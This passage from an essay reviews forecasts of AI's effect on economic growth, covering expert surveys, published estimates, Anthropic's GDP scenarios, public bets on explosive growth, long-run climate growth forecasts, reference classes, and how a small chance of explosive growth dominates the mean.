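If bottlenecks mostly delay explosive growth, forecasts for the next ten years reveal little about the rest of the century. Yet most published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy end by about 2035, and very few go beyond 2050.

### Expectations for 2030 and 2050

Most economists expect AI to improve a lot by 2030 and US growth to stay close to its recent rate. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took about eight hours on average.

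The economists forecast growth both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They gave this scenario a 14% chance.

For 2025–2029, every group's median forecast was growth of 2.4% or 2.5% a year. The table shows the medians for 2045–2049.

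| Group | Expected growth per year | Expected growth if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| People who work on AI | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

The economists forecast low growth even if AI advances rapidly. If machines could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5% two decades later. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. The forecasts may be low partly because the rapid scenario has AI outdoing people at "most" tasks, not all, and because respondents could assume that regulation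 or slow adoption would keep firms from using it.

The survey is weaker evidence about explosive growth. A 90th percentile of 7% leaves a 10% chance of higher growth, which could be 8% or 80%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the answers into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10%, although some experts had forecast much more. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed them little, but this adjustment can't correct for differences in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't.

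In a later survey by the institute, roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). They were answering a question about the world in general, not forecasting a growth rate.

### Why published estimates range from 0.07 to 30 points

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, most of them for about the next decade. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, and 12 of the 14 are below 3 points.

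The lowest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplies a few estimates. He estimates that AI can affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labor costs on those tasks. After allowing for non-labor costs, he finds that productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade.

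This method could not produce a forecast of explosive growth, whatever share of tasks AI took over. If firms used AI for every task and the savings on each stayed the same, the one-time gain would be about 15%. The formula leaves out reinvestment and faster research, the two feedbacks that drive growth in the models of full automation. It may still be a sensible way to estimate the effects of existing AI tools over ten years.

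The two highest estimates, 18 and 30 points, come from models and show what would follow if machines took over nearly all work within a few decades. Epoch AI's GATE model produced the 30-point estimate, but Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, told readers that he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Treating all 14 numbers as predictions of the same thing therefore overstates the disagreement.

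Only one estimate in the collection extends past 2050. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make US output 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075. The estimate excludes new products and improvements in quality.

### The $44 trillion scenario

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. This would take growth of 9% to 10% a year for four years. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026), Clark admitted that the number "sounds very outlandish", and the forecast came from one of the company's internal economic models.

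The number matches the most extreme of three scenarios Anthropic had published a month earlier. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives no probabilities for the scenarios and states that they "are not predictions."

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | Increase over an economy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
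| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. The model covers only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce a singularity. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

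Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents gave answers consistent with the extreme scenario. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, so the results depend on the model as well as on the public's views.

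In an earlier interview, Clark predicted much lower growth of 3% to 5%, partly because the physical world changes slowly, while some AI enthusiasts expected 20% to 30% (Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*). Moll and Imas consider a similar rate, 4% to 5%, a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

### Bets on fast growth

Forecasters lose little by being wrong about 2033 unless they have money at stake. In August 2026, five people agreed to bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in any one-year period by the end of 2033. On one side, the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. On the other, Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

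The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) address several problems in defining fast growth. Output per person in some quarter has to be 15% above the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. All payments rise with inflation.

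At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%. If MacAskill thought the chance was 40% and Moll thought it was 5%, MacAskill would expect to gain $10,000 on average and Moll $7,500. The bet shows that some people put the chance above 20% and others below, but not how far apart their estimates are. The bet may have grown since August, because EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) puts Moll's stake at $80,000 and names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson among the participants.

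MacAskill's side could win without explosive growth, since the bet requires only 15% growth in one country, well short of 30% for the world. An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders uses the 30% threshold. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either gross world product (GWP) or the world's primary energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak in some year before 2043. The energy condition is useful because it would detect a physical boom that a price-weighted index missed. Karnofsky and Bryan Caplan have bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044 (Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

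### The few forecasts that reach 2100

Full automation may not be possible until near the end of the period these forecasts and bets cover. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. AI has advanced quickly since that survey, but even if AI reaches that point in 2037, most of this century's growth under full automation would come after 2050.

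In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The participants then read one another's arguments, and the institute rewarded them for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing case. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' had not changed, so the gap had widened from fivefold to tenfold.

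The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarize the other side's arguments in a way that side would accept. Their forecasts still did not converge. The essay in Asterisk suggests that this is because the arguments on both sides are weak compared with people's prior beliefs. An economist who has seen growth stay at 2% despite computers and the internet will need strong evidence to expect 15%, and a growth model whose results depend on unmeasured parameters isn't strong evidence.

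This explanation fits the models, in which small changes to a few parameters can turn steady growth into a singularity. It also means that the average of the two groups, about 14%, would be a poor summary, because it is far from what the typical forecaster in either group believes.

Researchers who specialize in explosive growth give higher odds. Davidson's central estimate was about 30% for this century, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. People who expect explosive growth are probably more likely to study it, so these estimates may not reflect what other economists would conclude if they studied it as much.

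### Growth forecasts for climate policy

Climate economists have made the longest growth forecasts, because carbon dioxide emitted today will warm the planet for centuries and the cost of the damage depends partly on people's incomes at the time.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares experts' probability distributions for growth with estimates from a statistical method that uses only the slow-moving part of past growth. Its median forecast is that world output per person will grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100. The standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, which implies much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts did. If the distribution is normal, average growth has an 80% chance of falling between 0.7% and 3.5% a year.

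A small difference in average growth compounds into a very large difference in output. The table applies the same three growth rates to different periods. The last row is an illustration, since Christensen and colleagues stopped at 2100.

| Length of period | Output per person at 0.7% a year, as a multiple of the start | At 2.1% a year | At 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
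| 90 years | 1.9 | 6.5 | 22 |
| 290 years | 7.6 | 410 | 21,500 |

Output at the highest growth rate is three times output at the lowest after 40 years, and about 2,800 times after 290 years.

The range would widen much more slowly if good and bad years canceled out. If annual growth varied by 3 points and each year were independent of the others, the 90-year average would vary by only about 0.3 points. Christensen and colleagues' 1.1 points is more than three times as large because nobody knows whether the underlying trend will stay the same.

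*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) estimates the uncertainty in long-range growth forecasts using data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In its model, each country's output per person follows a shared worldwide trend, with a gap from that trend that may close slowly or hardly at all. Using all the countries together narrows the range of forecasts, but the range is still very wide 100 years ahead. One reason is that the data cover only one full century, which all the countries shared, so adding countries doesn't provide more centuries to learn from.

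Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, extended the projections to 2300 to estimate the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. They combined the statistical model with interviews in which growth experts gave their own probabilities for the coming centuries. The interviews allowed for possibilities that had no precedent in the 20th century, but they also made the result depend on the judgment of a few people.

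### Why the 20th century seems to rule out an explosion

A model fitted to 20th-century data assigns almost no probability to explosive growth, because output per person in the leading economies grew by about 2% a year throughout the century. The model's estimate of how far growth tends to move from its trend is based on those data, and a jump to 30% a year would be far outside their range.

If output per person grew by 2% a year for 70 years after 2010 and then by 30% a year for 20 years, average growth over the 90 years would be 7.6% a year. That is five standard deviations above Christensen and colleagues' median. With a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of growth that high is about 1 in 4 million.

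The bell curve's probability of fast growth is too low to believe, because it assumes the model is right, and the model can't represent machines that replace workers and do research. If there were a 1% chance that machines will do this and cause growth that fast, that chance would be more than 40,000 times as large as the bell curve's probability. The true odds depend almost entirely on how likely the model is to be wrong, which can't be estimated from its own data.

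A structural break is economists' term for a lasting change in how a system behaves. World output grew by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820. Someone who extended that trend from 1820 would have missed the last large break, predicting that output would not quite triple by 2019. On Roodman's figures it grew more than 90-fold. Breaks can also slow growth, as when falling birth rates kept population below von Foerster's forecast. Allowing for breaks should therefore widen a forecast's range in both directions.

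### Choosing what to count

Instead of using a growth model, forecasters can ask how often something similar has happened before. The answer depends heavily on which set of similar cases, called a reference class, they choose.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much. If an event has not happened in n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next m years is

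m / (n + m + 1)

As far as anyone knows, world output has never grown by 30% in a year. The table applies the rule to the 74 years from 2027 to 2100.

| Record used | Years without explosive growth | Chance of at least one such year by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1900 | 126 | 37% |
| Since the year 1 | 2,025 | 3.5% |
| Since 10,000 BCE | about 12,000 | 0.6% |

Starting in 1900 gives a figure above the AI experts' 25%, while starting in the year 1 gives a figure close to the superforecasters' 2.5%. The rule treats every year as equally informative, which is clearly wrong, since nobody could have built a robot in the year 500. But no starting year is obviously correct.

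Counting eras instead of years changes the answer again. In Hanson's sequence, growth became much faster both when farming replaced hunting and when industry replaced farming. Since this happened two times out of two, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that it will happen the next time. This estimate has no date attached and is based on only two cases. Counting technologies instead would give a much lower chance for AI, because none of electricity, cars or computers raised growth to even 10% a year.

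These classes lead to such different forecasts because each leaves out most of what people know about AI. The more strongly a forecaster believes that full automation would be unlike earlier inventions, the less useful the classes are, and the more the forecast has to rely on models of how an automated economy would work.

### A small chance that sets the average

A forecast can also differ greatly depending on whether it reports the median or the mean. The median is the outcome with half of the probability on either side. The mean weights every outcome by its probability, so a very large outcome can dominate the mean even if unlikely.

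Suppose there is a 95% chance that the world economy will grow by 2% a year for the next 75 years, which would make it 4.4 times as large. There is a 5% chance that it will grow by 2% for 25 years and then by 30% for 50 years, which would make it about 817,000 times as large. The median is 4.4. The mean is

0.95 × 4.4 + 0.05 × 817,000 ≈ 41,000

The explosive case is unlikely, but it accounts for more than 99.9% of the mean. The table shows the effect of changing its probability and of adding a level ceiling.

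| Chance of explosive growth | Median output, as a multiple of today's | Mean with no ceiling | Mean with a ceiling of 3,000 | Mean with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 8,200 | 34 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 41,000 | 154 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 204,000 | 753 | 28 |

The ceiling of 3,000 is the earlier estimate for an economy that stays on Earth. With a 5% chance of explosive growth, this ceiling cuts the mean from 41,000 to 154 but leaves the median unchanged. If ordinary growth also varied, the 5% chance would raise the median growth rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, based on Christensen and colleagues' figures.

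The ceiling therefore affects the mean much more than it affects the date when growth ends. Raising it from 3,000 to 30,000 would extend 30% growth by only nine years but increase the mean almost tenfold, from 154 to about 1,500. Anyone who reports expected output for 2100 without stating a ceiling is still making a strong assumption about physical limits, perhaps unknowingly.

Averaging growth rates instead of output levels gives a different summary of the same forecast. In the example with no ceiling, the explosive case has average growth of 19.9% a year, so the mean growth rate across cases is only 2.9%. But an economy that reached the mean level of output, 41,000 times today's, would have grown by 15% a year.

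The mean also exceeds the median in less extreme forecasts. RAND, a research organization, ran simulations comparing AI that can fully replace workers with AI that only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, but the median gain was 2.6 points. Under the climate forecasts' bell curve, which includes no explosive growth, mean output after 290 years would be more than 100 times the median if the uncertainty about average growth stayed the same.

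The median better describes what will probably happen, while the mean is better for a quantity that adds up, such as the total resources people can expect to have. But well-being rises more slowly than output, so the mean of output overstates how much the explosive case should count in most decisions.

### What 18 months of results can show

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. Advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

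Todd made the same mistake. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. Yet when he extended the existing trend to project AI's abilities at the end of 2026, his projection turned out to be too low.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo had helped to write, in which AI reached superintelligence in 2027. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

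Todd's results are a good reason to expect AI sooner than superforecasters do, and to give less weight to their 2.5% chance of very fast growth by 2100. How much less is hard to say. Suppose someone initially weights the superforecasters and the AI experts equally, which gives a combined probability of about 14%. If they then decide that the past 18 months' results were twice as likely if the experts understood AI better, the combined probability rises to 17.5%. If they decide the results were ten times as likely, it rises to 23%.

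Even that may be too large a change, because the forecasts Todd scored were mostly about AI, while the disagreement about growth is mostly about the economy. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected only modest growth even in the rapid scenario, so they could accept all of Todd's findings and keep most of their forecast. Testing their view would require data on output after firms have used very capable AI for some years.

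These forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. All of them covered the same 18 months, so a single unexpected advance could have made dozens of them wrong at once. That period is also only about 2% of the time left until 2100. The group that best predicts the next year of AI research may have no advantage in predicting how governments, energy supplies and consumers will respond over decades.

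AI forecasters may eventually help. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds. One difficult kind is the conditional question, such as how fast the economy would grow if machines could do all work. No one can score the answer if the condition is never met.

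A forecast can be accurate for much longer than 18 months and still be wrong over a century. Von Foerster's population formula, for example, held for about three decades before it failed.
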